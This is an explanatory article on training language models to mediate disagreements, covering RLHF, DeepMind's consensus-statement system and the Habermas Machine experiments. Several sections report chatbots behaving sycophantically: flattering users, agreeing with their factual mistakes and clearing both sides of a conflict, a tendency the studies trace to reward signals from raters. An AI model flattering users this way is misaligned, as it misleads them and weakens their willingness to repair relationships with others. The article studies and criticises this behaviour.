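# Training language models to strengthen cooperation among the people who use them

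## Training for one user and training for a group

A large language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Most of that further training involves one person at a time. Someone types a request, the model replies, and the reply is rated for quality. In a smaller line of research, which began around 2022, researchers have trained models to help several people who disagree. Some of these models write a statement that every member of a group could sign. Others sort a crowd's opinions, or support a discussion while the members reach their own conclusion. Researchers disagree about which of these jobs a model should do, and some doubt that it should aim for agreement at all.

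### How an assistant learns from preferences

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual training sequence. The developer starts with a base model, which can continue text but has not been trained as an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on ideal responses written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, and the developer scores them using a set of reward signals and updates the model to make the higher-scoring kind of response more likely.

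One common reward signal comes from human preferences. People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they like better. Nobody could do this for every answer the model produces in training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict how much a person will like a given text. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer a score r and ties the scores to the choices:

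P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means that people should prefer A about 73% of the time.

The developer then trains the assistant to score well without changing it too much. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this step of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) mathematically in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In the ideal case, an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β measures how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose the model used to give two answers equally often, and one scores a point higher because 73% of raters preferred it. With β at 2, that answer becomes about 7.4 times as likely as the other, and the model gives it 88% of the time.

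That amplification matters because raters tend to like agreement. An assistant is called sycophantic when it agrees with its user excessively or flatters them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that training makes sycophancy more common when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, and they trace the cause to comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Collecting data from both sides of an issue does not remove the problem. If raters favour the pro-tax answer when the user supports a tax and the anti-tax answer when the user opposes it, the data look balanced, but the reward model still learns to score agreement more highly.

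Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions, added a mistaken belief on the user's part, and had publicly available reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the top-scoring one, agreement rose on those prompts and fell on the rest, which were the majority. Yet a model trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often overall than its counterpart trained only with supervised fine-tuning. These questions also had right answers, which domestic quarrels seldom have. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) looked at personal advice and found that the preference datasets developers use in training implicitly reward flattering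 replies.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In earlier trials, a small number of users had tried the model and liked it. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after releasing it.

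### Two flatmates and one quarrel

Suppose Maya and Tom share a flat. Tom's partner now stays most nights, and the energy bill has gone up by £40 a month. Maya has started turning the heating down without telling anyone. Left to themselves, Maya would settle if Tom paid at least £25 of the increase, and Tom would pay up to £30, so both would accept any amount in that range.

Each of them first describes the quarrel to a chatbot alone. Maya reads that her frustration is understandable and that people who bring guests should cover the cost. Tom reads that having a partner over is a normal part of living somewhere, and that secretly changing the thermostat was petty. Both give their replies a thumbs-up. Maya now wants £35 and Tom will pay no more than £20, so there is no longer an amount both would accept.

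The training described above would not count this as a failure. Maya's and Tom's conversations are each scored only on what the user wrote and how the chatbot replied, so what happens in the kitchen afterwards affects neither score. The chatbot also has only one user's account in each conversation. *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* (2026), an interview study with young adults in the United States, raised this problem specifically about conflicts. One participant said that people give the chatbot only "a small snapshot" of what is going on.

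*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) measured how often chatbots tell both parties to a conflict that they were not at fault. The study drew on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and the community votes on whether the poster was at fault. For 1,000 conflicts, it gave each model two versions, one from each party, and asked only for a verdict. In one pair, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and the mother asks whether she was wrong to go. Both were told they were not at fault. In the consumer apps, ChatGPT-5.3 cleared both parties in about 45% of pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 43%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 38% and Gemini 3 Flash in 21%.

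The same models behaved differently through developer interfaces, where ChatGPT's rate was 20%, Claude's 22% and Gemini's 11%, while DeepSeek's was 82%. Klem and Peters could not tell which features of the apps caused the differences. Their one-word format is also more restrictive than ordinary use, since a full reply to Maya could side with her about the bill and still mention the thermostat.

### What flattery does to the wish to make up

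The main evidence on how such replies affect people comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people. Their 2025 preprint of the same title reported two experiments with 1,604 people.

The team first measured how often 11 models endorsed users' actions. On general advice questions, the models did so 48% more than human advisers, who did so 39% of the time. On 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time, although the community had found the poster at fault in every case.

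In the experiments, participants received either a flattering reply, which endorsed their conduct, or a disapproving one. They then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour. Two experiments used imagined conflicts. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. The table shows the difference flattery made to the ratings, in points on a 7-point scale, with the relative change in brackets.

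| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, reply attributed to a human or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Own past conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

The effects are considerably smaller, but still present, when the conflict is real. Neither the style of the reply nor its supposed author changed them. In an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after a flattering one. Cheng and colleagues also found that the flattering replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may partly explain the effects. Participants rated the flattering replies 9–15% higher in quality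 and were about 13% more likely to say they would come back, so a developer who trains on such ratings favours the replies that made people less willing to repair the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues compared approval only with disapproval, so some of the gap may come from criticism making people more contrite. They left out a neutral condition because readers often took neutral replies as tacit approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one of their studies, with 1,099 people, participants who had a single flattering conversation about a conflict did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had a neutral one. Blame and perspective-taking are different measures from willingness to apologise, but they are close enough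 to suggest that the *Science* figures overstate the effect of flattery alone.

A longer study of 1,364 people was less reassuring. Over three weeks of regular conversations, those with the flattering assistant reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social contacts than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people. In a separate test, 500 participants tried flattering, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6% wanted to continue with the flattering one.

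Warning users that a model may flatter them seems to do little to reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a flattering model about real conflicts. Some saw a banner warning that the model might validate them even when they were wrong. The warning lowered trust in the model. It had no reliable effect on how right people felt or on their willingness to repair the relationship, though the margins of error don't rule out a small benefit.

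All these experiments followed only one party to a conflict. None tested what happens when the other party also has a separate conversation, so the case of Maya and Tom, in which both positions harden at once, is inferred from what happened to one side.

### Endorsement, convergence and cooperation

The obvious alternative is to train a model on what both flatmates think of the same proposal, so that its reward depends on several people's ratings at once. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a system of this kind built at DeepMind. Such a model needs a definition of success, and discussions of the subject often confuse three definitions.

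A group statement is a text written on behalf of a group for its members to endorse. Endorsement is how strongly a member says they agree with it, usually on a 7-point scale. Maya and Tom might both give six out of seven to "frequent guests should contribute to the bills" and still disagree about what counts as frequent. Convergence means that the members' own opinions move closer together, for example if Maya comes down to £30 and Tom comes up to it. To detect it, a researcher has to ask for their opinions before and after. Cooperation means acting together for joint benefit, for example if Tom sends the money every month and Maya leaves the thermostat alone.

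Any of these can happen without the others. Flatmates can sign a vague sentence and change nothing, or agree on what a fair share is and still not pay it. They can also follow a cleaning rota for years even though both think it is unfair. Bakker and colleagues call consensus a prerequisite for cooperation, but this is too strong as a general rule, since the flatmates who follow the rota cooperate without agreeing that it is fair. The willingness to repair that Cheng and colleagues measured is closest to cooperation, but it is a measure of what people intended to do, not what they did.

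A mediator is a person or model that collects members' views and proposes text or terms they could all accept. For example, a model that read both flatmates' accounts and suggested £28 a month would be a mediator. A facilitator supports a group's own conversation without writing its conclusion. The chatbot in *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), a study of couples, acted somewhat like a facilitator. Partners answered its prompts together, and participants often described it as a neutral party that could ease disagreements.

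The other two terms describe ways to turn individual judgements into a group choice. A social welfare function combines members' numerical scores for an option into one group score. Suppose a third flatmate, Priya, moves in, and the three score one draft agreement 7, 7 and 1 and another 5, 4 and 4. Averaging the scores favours the first draft (5 against 4.3), while using only the lowest score favours the second (4 against 1). A social choice rule is a voting rule that turns members' rankings of options into a group choice. Under the simplest such rule, the option with the most first places wins, so the first draft would win by two to one. Rankings carry less information than scores, but using them does not require assuming that Tom's 4 means the same as Priya's.

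People who work on these systems hold four views of what a model should do for a group. The first is that it should act as a mediator and write a statement that all the members will endorse. The second is that it should represent the range of views in the group, or be rewarded for text that wins approval from people who usually disagree. The third is that it should act as a facilitator, helping people talk to each other and leaving the conclusion to them. The fourth is that developers should not optimise for agreement.

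## How a model is trained to write a statement the whole group will endorse

The idea of training a model to write one statement for a whole group goes back to a system that Bakker and colleagues built at DeepMind in 2022. They made two models from Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The first drafts statements from the members' written opinions. The second, a reward model, estimates how much each member would agree with each draft. The group receives the draft with the best combined estimate.

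### Questions, opinions and ratings

The team wrote 152 questions about British public policy, such as whether to ban short-haul flights within the UK. They gave Chinchilla ten of these at a time and had it continue the list, until they had 3,500 new questions. They then checked every question by hand and removed unsuitable ones, including any that made no sense, needed technical knowledge or seemed likely to provoke extremist or discriminatory views. This left 2,922 questions. They set aside 302 of these, on topics absent from the training questions, to test the system.

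Altogether, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in 746 groups of four or five. For each question, participants first rated a plain proposal, such as "We should lower the speed limit on roads", which showed how divided the group was. They then had five minutes to write their own opinion in 10 to 200 words. The model drafted group statements while they waited. Participants rated each statement on two 7-point scales, one for how much they agreed with it and one for how well written and well argued it was. They rated everything twice. The team discarded the ratings of about a third of the people who supplied training data because their two sets of answers were too inconsistent.

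At the start, the team had no model trained to write the drafts, so they prompted Chinchilla. The prompt described a citizens' jury, listed the question and the opinions, and ended where the jury's consensus view should begin, so Chinchilla continued the text by writing that view. Later prompts also included three examples from earlier sessions.

### Training the two models

Bakker and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train the drafting model on statements that participants had rated highly for quality. They give the cut-off in their main text as an average of at least 6 out of 7, but in their appendix they apply it only to the examples they used to check progress and require an average above 5 for the training examples. They had tried cut-offs from 4 to 6 and found that 5 worked best. They ignored the agreement ratings at this stage so that the drafts would still take a variety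 of positions. Fine-tuning therefore trained the model to write good group statements, and the reward model was needed to choose a position that would suit a particular group.

The reward model takes in a question, one person's opinion and one statement, and returns a single number. It receives nothing else about the person and none of the other members' opinions. To train it, the team turned participants' ratings into comparisons between pairs of statements. Each participant rated six statements per question, which gives up to 15 pairs. The team dropped pairs whose ratings differed by a point or less, since such small differences are weak evidence of which statement the person preferred.

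Suppose that a person with opinion o preferred statement A to statement B on question q. Bakker and colleagues used the standard cross-entropy loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted that choice. Written with the Bradley–Terry formula given earlier, it is:

loss = −ln P(A preferred to B) = ln(1 + e^−(r(q, o, A) − r(q, o, B)))

If the two statements have equal scores, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.31 when A scores one point higher and rises to 1.31 when B does. Training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss, so the model gradually learns to give higher scores to the statements that people with a given opinion tend to prefer.

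### Choosing one draft out of sixteen

When a new group submits its opinions, the drafting model writes 16 candidate statements. It receives the opinions in a different random order each time, so nobody benefits from always being first. The reward model then scores every candidate once for each member, which makes 80 scores for a group of five. In the main version, the system averages the members' scores for each candidate and shows the group the candidate with the highest average. The designers can replace the average with another formula without retraining either model.

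Unlike in ordinary chatbot training, the reward model only picks from what the drafting model has already written. Bakker and colleagues cite earlier studies in which this method worked at least as well as reinforcement learning.

In one test question, four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home, and three of them opposed a ban. The selected statement sided with the majority, supporting a ban in public places but not in the home. Two members strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the one who wanted a ban somewhat disagreed, for an average rating of 5.5. A draft from the same model without the selection step proposed a ban only where children are present, and its average was 4.

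The team ran the whole procedure twice. In the first cycle they had no reward model, so participants rated unselected drafts from the prompted Chinchilla. In the second, new participants rated drafts that the trained drafting model had written and the trained reward model had picked. The team then retrained both models from the original Chinchilla on the data from both cycles (3,880 statements and 10,434 pairs). They stopped after two cycles because each was expensive and the second made the reward model only about 1% more accurate.

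### What the 2022 tests found

In the main evaluation, Bakker and colleagues compared the full system with three simpler versions. One used a single draft from the fine-tuned model, without selection. The other two were the original Chinchilla, prompted with three examples or with none. A version won a round if the group agreed more, on average, with its statements. Excluding ties, the full system won more than 70% of rounds against the prompted versions. It also beat the single-draft version, by a smaller but statistically reliable margin. Its advantage was about the same on unfamiliar topics.

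Training made up for much of the difference in size between models. In a separate experiment with 224 people, the team trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model in the same way. This small model lost to the large trained model in 59% of rounds, but it beat the large prompted model, which was 50 times its size, in about 75%. The small model had some help, because its training data consisted of statements that the large model had written.

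In about half of all rounds, the members had been on different sides of the opening proposal. The table covers only those divisive rounds.

| Version | Statements less divisive than the proposal | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, best of 16 drafts | 65.6% | 40.8% |
| Fine-tuned, single draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
| Prompted with three examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Prompted without examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |

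A statement had unanimous support if every member at least somewhat agreed with it. The full system achieved this in 40.8% of divisive rounds, seven percentage points more than the plain prompt, though the margins of error overlap. Fine-tuning alone raised agreement in general but did not make unanimity more common than prompting did. The improvement appeared only when the system could choose among 16 drafts.

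The team also compared the system's statements with human writing. Participants rated the other members' opinions alongside three statements from the system. They rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on unfamiliar topics. This is a fairly easy test, because the people who wrote the opinions were giving their own views and not trying to win anyone over. The result does not show how the system compares with a person who is trying to find a compromise.

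A stricter test was whether the statements reflected the particular group, since a model could do well by writing sensible remarks that most people in Britain would accept, whatever the group had written. Without telling the participants, the researchers had the system write some statements from only three or four of the five opinions. Members whose opinions had been left out agreed less, by an average of 0.47 points on the 7-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). They rated the statements' quality almost the same as everyone else did, with a difference of 0.10 that could easily be chance. So the opinions did shape the statements, and the lower agreement was not simply a response to worse writing. The gap is still modest. Some of those left out probably shared a view with someone whose opinion was included, which would make the gap smaller, but a good deal of the statements'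 appeal could also have been generic.

The full system draws on the group's opinions but does not always combine them. In a randomly chosen example about subsidising house prices, it wrote one opening sentence and then copied one participant's opinion word for word, including a remark that began "I wouldn't want". Bakker and colleagues also say they don't know exactly why people preferred the system's statements. They suggest that people may rate a text as high quality because they agree with it, and warn that confident writers could then have more influence over the result.

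### From scores to votes

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe the system's successor, the Habermas Machine, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will come to agree. The new system still uses a drafting model to write 16 candidate statements and a reward model to judge them. The drafting model is again a fine-tuned Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters, but the reward model has only 1.4 billion. The training data came from 2,473 people in 578 groups, who discussed 1,630 questions.

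The main change is in how the system picks a winner. Participants in the training sessions ranked the statements as well as rating them, and the reward model learned from the rankings. When the system is in use, it predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts by taking the reward model's scores for that person and keeping only their order. It then uses these predicted rankings in a simulated election, with a voting rule called the Schulze method. This rule prevents a group of nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote and letting a less popular one win, which is a real risk when one model writes all the drafts.

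Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain the change in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*. Averaging relies on comparing different people's scores, and it may reward people who exaggerate. Such comparisons may also be unreliable because the training loss depends only on the difference between two statements' scores for the same person. Adding three points to every score the reward model predicts for Maya wouldn't change the loss, so training doesn't guarantee that a score of 3 means the same for Maya as for Tom.

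The Habermas Machine adds a stage to the 2022 process, which ended once people had rated the statements. People now write critiques of the leading statement, and the system drafts new versions in response. The same two models handle this stage, with the critiques as additional input.

### One question, from opinions to revised statement

*Habermas Machine*, an online explainer based on the paper and its supplementary materials, includes a session in which five people considered whether voting should be compulsory. Each first rated their agreement and wrote a short opinion in private.

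Normally, the drafting model would then write 16 candidates from the five opinions, the reward model would predict five rankings, and the simulated election would produce one winner. The system would repeat this until it had four statements to show the group. This session was part of an experiment on the system's components, so each of the four statements came from a different version of the system. The participants ranked the four statements, and the same voting rule was applied to their actual rankings to choose the winner.

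The statement from the full Habermas Machine won. It acknowledged that compulsory voting might have benefits but mainly argued against it, and it proposed that the government invest in non-coercive ways to raise turnout. None of the five participants had suggested this compromise, so the model did more than summarize their opinions.

The participants then wrote private critiques of the winning statement. The drafting model received the original opinions, the first winner and the critiques. All the new statements changed only minor details of the old one. This time the group chose the one from the fine-tuned drafting model without a simulated election. One participant had dropped out by then. At the end, four of the five held that the government should not fine people for failing to vote, and one still dissented.

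A standard session has one more step, in which participants choose between the winning statement from before the critiques and the one from after. The whole process takes about 15 minutes per question.

### Which component matters most

The four versions in that session belonged to an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to find out what each contributes. One version had both the fine-tuned drafting model and the simulated election, two each had only one of these, and the last was a prompted Chinchilla with neither. Tessler and colleagues collected data from three sets of participants, 1,692 people in all, partly for the ablation. They report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election, meaning the reward model together with the voting rule, contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed strongly.

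This agrees with the 2022 results, where unanimity became more common only with selection. It also fits the training, because the drafting model learned from statements that people considered well written, whether or not they agreed with them. The reward model holds most of the information about who would agree with what, and that information can influence the outcome only if there are several drafts to choose from.

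In the three sets of participants, people preferred the revised statement to the original between 64% and 68% of the time. But they had just written critiques, and people tend to value something more when they have worked for it. To test whether the critiques improved the text itself, apart from any satisfaction people got from writing them, Tessler and colleagues ran a further experiment with 245 people, all of whom wrote critiques. The participants then ranked statements from a system that had received the critiques and from one that had not. They ranked the statements based on the critiques higher, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for length.

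### Whether newer models still need the training

Chinchilla dates from 2022, and the prompted versions in these experiments had not been trained as assistants. Beating them is therefore weak evidence that a current chatbot would need special training to do the same job. Tessler and colleagues note that a Habermas Machine could be built entirely from prompted chatbots.

The *Science* paper compares the fine-tuned system with only one later model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model from 2024. Tessler and colleagues state that their smaller fine-tuned model performed better, but according to *Habermas Machine*, the test only measured how well the models predicted people's rankings. The researchers gave Gemini a person's opinion and the candidate statements. In one version they asked it for a ranking, and in another they ranked the statements by the probability Gemini assigned to their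 wording. Both methods did better than chance but significantly worse than the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. The result supports using a trained reward model, at least over a 2024 chatbot, but it doesn't show which model writes better drafts, because nobody rated statements written by Gemini.

Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, did compare finished statements. They ran DeepMind's publicly released prompted version of the Habermas Machine on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and compared its statements with those from the original fine-tuned system. To score a statement, they prompted Llama with one member's opinion and measured perplexity, which is how improbable the statement's wording was under the model. They used the highest perplexity for any member, so the score reflected the worst-served person. The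 prompted version averaged 9.67 and the original 15.69, where lower is better.

Prompting scored clearly better, but the measure is doubtful. The same Llama model wrote the prompted statements and scored both sets, and a model usually assigns higher probability to writing in its own style. Blair and Larson suggest that the original may have scored badly because it came from a different model. They used only three questions and had no people judge the results. When they compared a similar measure with ratings from 42 people, the correlation was "still somewhat low".

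Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) report a more recent comparison in *Habermolt*. On their platform, an AI agent interviews each user and then deliberates on that user's behalf. The team tried ten ways of producing a single statement from the agents' opinions, all using Gemini 3 Flash without fine-tuning. Two other models judged which statements represented the users better, with a single call to Gemini as the benchmark. The platform's own method, in which agents propose statements and rank them over several weeks, beat the single call in 62% of comparisons according to one judge and 93% according to the other.

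The method most like the Habermas Machine did much worse. Gemini wrote 15 candidates and the agents ranked them. The winner beat the single call in only 24% or 36% of comparisons, so a simulated election doesn't guarantee a better statement. The candidates may have been part of the problem, since the prompt asked for 15 deliberately different policy directions, whereas the Habermas Machine samples its candidates repeatedly from a model trained to write for the whole group. The rankings also came from prompted agents rather than a model trained on people's choices.

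These figures also call for caution because they come from ten deliberations, and the two judges sometimes disagreed sharply. When Low and colleagues told Gemini to be specific, one judge preferred the result to the benchmark 26% of the time and the other 87%. The researchers did not include the fine-tuned Habermas Machine in their comparison.

These studies do not show whether prompted models from 2025 and 2026 match the fine-tuned system, because none of them had people rate statements from both. A current chatbot could well write better drafts than Chinchilla but still be worse than a small trained model at predicting which draft a particular person would choose. Tessler and colleagues expected the best results from giving a larger, newer model the same specialised training.

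## What happened when groups used the trained mediator

Between January and August 2023, Tessler and colleagues tested the Habermas Machine with groups of UK residents. The study involved 5,734 people, including those whose ratings trained the system. The team registered its sample sizes, exclusion rules and main analyses in advance, which made it harder to pick favourable results afterwards.

A typical group had five members and discussed three questions in about an hour. Besides rating the group statements, members recorded their own position on each question before the first discussion and after the last, for example by rating how strongly they agreed that "Taxes are too high". The researchers could therefore separately measure how much members endorsed the group statements and how much their own positions converged.

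### The contest with human mediators

The researchers recruited 439 participants in groups of six and picked one member of each group at random to act as mediator. The mediators were trained to write group statements and could earn up to about half as much again if the group preferred what they wrote. In each round the machine also wrote a statement, and the other members compared the two. They preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The machine's estimated chance of winning was 57.5% in a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants, with an uncertainty range of 53.5% to 61.4%.

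An ordinary participant with a cash incentive still won more than two in five comparisons. Members also rated the machine's statements more highly, with about 36% greater odds of a higher endorsement rating and about 54% greater odds of a higher quality rating. The machine's statements were longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected ratings, but the advantage in endorsement remained after the researchers allowed for length.

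Another 155 people, who had not taken part in the discussions, judged the statements on nine qualities. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, less illogical, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. They saw no reliable difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly, included the minority's view or was polarising. Yet Tessler and colleagues write in their abstract that outside judges rated the machine higher for perceived fairness, and *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), a paper on using AI to scale up deliberation, repeats the claim. The detailed results do not support it. The closest finding is that the machine's statements seemed less like one person's opinion, which does not show that they were fair to everyone in the group.

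We can also learn little about professional mediators from this result. The human mediators were amateurs drawn from the same pool as the other participants, and the format kept them from doing much of what a professional does. They could not question the members or rewrite a draft after hearing objections, because the researchers left out the critique round. The test compared only first drafts, so we don't know how well a skilled mediator would have done with a second attempt. The machine's clearest advantage was speed, since it produced a statement in seconds while the human mediators needed several minutes.

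People may also judge a text differently when they think a machine wrote it. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, suggests that people may be less likely to praise or blame a machine, or to endorse an offer from one, because they see it as neutral, without emotions or strategic motives. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, from the research group MINT, Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg argue in a letter to *Science* that participants' trust in the system may come from misunderstanding design choices such as how it ranks statements.

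### How far members' own opinions moved

Tessler and colleagues measured convergence with what they call the group agreement index. It is the gap between the two sides, whichever is larger:

group agreement = | % of members who agree − % of members who disagree |

Suppose four members of a group agree that taxes are too high and one disagrees. The index is 80 − 20 = 60. If the dissenter becomes neutral, the index rises to 80, and if they come to agree, it reaches 100. If a second member joins the dissenter instead, it falls to 20. The index counts only which side people are on, so it stays at 60 if the dissenter moves from "strongly disagree" to "somewhat disagree".

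The main experiments involved the same three cohorts as the ablation, 1,692 people in all. In a separate control experiment, 372 people wrote their opinions and then read and rated each other's, without any group statement.

| Participants | What they read | Change in group agreement (points) |
|---|---|---|
| First cohort | Statements from the machine | +8.6 |
| Second cohort | Statements from the machine | +9.3 |
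| Third cohort | Statements from the machine | +5.9 |
| Control | Each other's opinions | −0.5 |

The rise averages about eight points across the three cohorts. One dissenter switching to the larger side in every fifth discussion would be enough to produce a rise of that size, if nobody else moved. In the first cohort, the share of groups with every member on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%, and the other two cohorts showed similar increases. Unanimity here refers to people's own positions on the question, whereas in the 2022 experiments it meant that everyone supported the statement.

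In surveys at the end of each round, participants reported that their view had not changed 60.3% of the time and that it had moved closer to the group's view 30.1% of the time. Yet 66.6% of the time they chose the final group statement, over their own original opinion, as the best expression of what they now thought. Because 60.3% and 66.6% add up to more than 100%, participants must have preferred the group statement while reporting no change of view in at least a quarter of cases.

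The control is important because members also learn what the others think from a group statement. If that information were enough to bring people together, the control groups should have converged, but they did not, and the difference between them and the mediated groups was statistically reliable. However, the mediator was not the only difference between the two procedures. People in the main cohorts also wrote critiques and saw a second set of statements, either of which could have made them think harder about the question, while control participants only read and rated. The control participants never talked to each other, so the study does not show whether the machine brings people closer than an ordinary conversation would.

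Some evidence suggests that the critiques were not essential. Groups in the contest with human mediators wrote none, yet their opinions converged to a similar extent in rounds where the human's statement won. The explainer *Habermas Machine* likewise reports that human mediators raised group agreement about as much as the machine did. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the cause may be caucus mediation itself, in which a mediator hears from each person privately and then proposes something to all of them. This analysis was exploratory and not planned as a main test. If it is right, a willing amateur could bring about the same change of opinion, and the trained model's advantages are speed and text that people like somewhat more.

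Participants who endorsed the final statement more strongly were also more influenced by the initial positions of the rest of their group. The researchers take this as a sign that a good statement helped people change their views. The reverse is also possible, since someone who has already come to share the group's view has more reason to like its statement.

### Minority influence on the text and on opinions

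The main cohorts completed 1,047 rounds, and in 77% of them the members started on different sides. To measure how much the minority influenced the statements in these rounds, the researchers used a sentence encoder, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each question they encoded a plain "yes" statement and a plain "no" statement and drew a line between them. They could then place every opinion and group statement along that line.

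If the average minority opinion sits at 0 on the line and the average majority opinion at 100, a statement at 71 gives the minority a weight of 0.29. The team found this weight for the initial statements, and it matches the average size of the minority, which was 29% of the group. After the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, equivalent to a statement at 64, so the minority had slightly more influence than its numbers would suggest. This is probably because the first statement pleased the majority, so the minority wrote the stronger objections and the machine took them into account. Participants preferred the revised statements in all three cohorts, so the revisions did not simply satisfy the minority at the majority's expense.

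People's own opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the rounds that began with disagreement, and the minority grew in 20–26%. If people had changed sides at random, majorities would have tended to shrink, because they have more members to lose. The researchers also checked whether members moved towards the majority because they had read more statements that leaned that way, and found no such relationship.

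The two results are compatible because a statement can make concessions to the minority while the group's members move toward the majority. For example, a revised statement might say that the voting age should stay at 18 but that schools should do more to involve teenagers in politics. That concession may be what allows a supporter of votes at 16 to accept the majority's answer, though the experiments don't show that this is how it happened. The weight of 0.36 describes the text, so it doesn't measure which side prevailed in the group.

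The weight is also a rough measure, since an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how its writer had rated the question. The weight is also an average over many groups, and Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that an average guarantees nothing for the minority in any particular group.

### The virtual citizens' assembly

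A citizens' assembly brings together a randomly chosen but representative group of people to discuss public policy. For their final experiment, Tessler and colleagues worked with the Sortition Foundation, a nonprofit that helps run these assemblies. The foundation recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions in April and May 2023 and followed the same procedure as in the main experiments. The sessions did not include expert testimony or fact-finding, which a real assembly would normally have.

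In this sample, endorsement was about as high as before, group agreement rose again, and people again preferred the revised statements. These results address one concern about the main cohorts, which was that their members had volunteered through a website for paid online work.

Unlike in the other experiments, all the groups in the assembly discussed the same nine questions, so the groups could be compared. On five of the questions, opinion across the whole assembly shifted in one direction.

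| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

On asylum, a minority position became a narrow majority. The evidence is strong for prisons and asylum but weaker for the other three questions, where the changes passed only the usual threshold for statistical significance. The analysis was exploratory and tested nine questions, so one result of that strength could easily be due to chance. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically reliable. Views on Brexit did not change. Tessler said in a February 2025 talk, described in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), that the shifts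 in opinion were small but significant and that deeply entrenched issues remained largely unaffected.

When many separate groups move the same way after using the same model, the model may have pushed them. To test this, the team calculated how often the model's statements fell on the "agree" side of a group's middle opinion, then checked whether groups that received more of these statements moved further towards agreement. They found no reliable relationship (coefficient 0.11, standard error 0.07, p = 0.15).

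Tessler and colleagues conclude in the article's summary that the shifts "were not attributable to biases in the AI", which is a firmer claim than the test justifies. The estimate is slightly in the direction that bias would produce, and its margin of error includes both no effect and an effect about twice as large as the one observed. The method could also detect only a slant in where a statement fell on the yes–no line, so it would miss a model that stayed in the middle but gave one side the more persuasive arguments. Every group in the assembly used the machine, so the results can't show how opinion on asylum or prisons would have moved without it.

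### The argument for much larger groups

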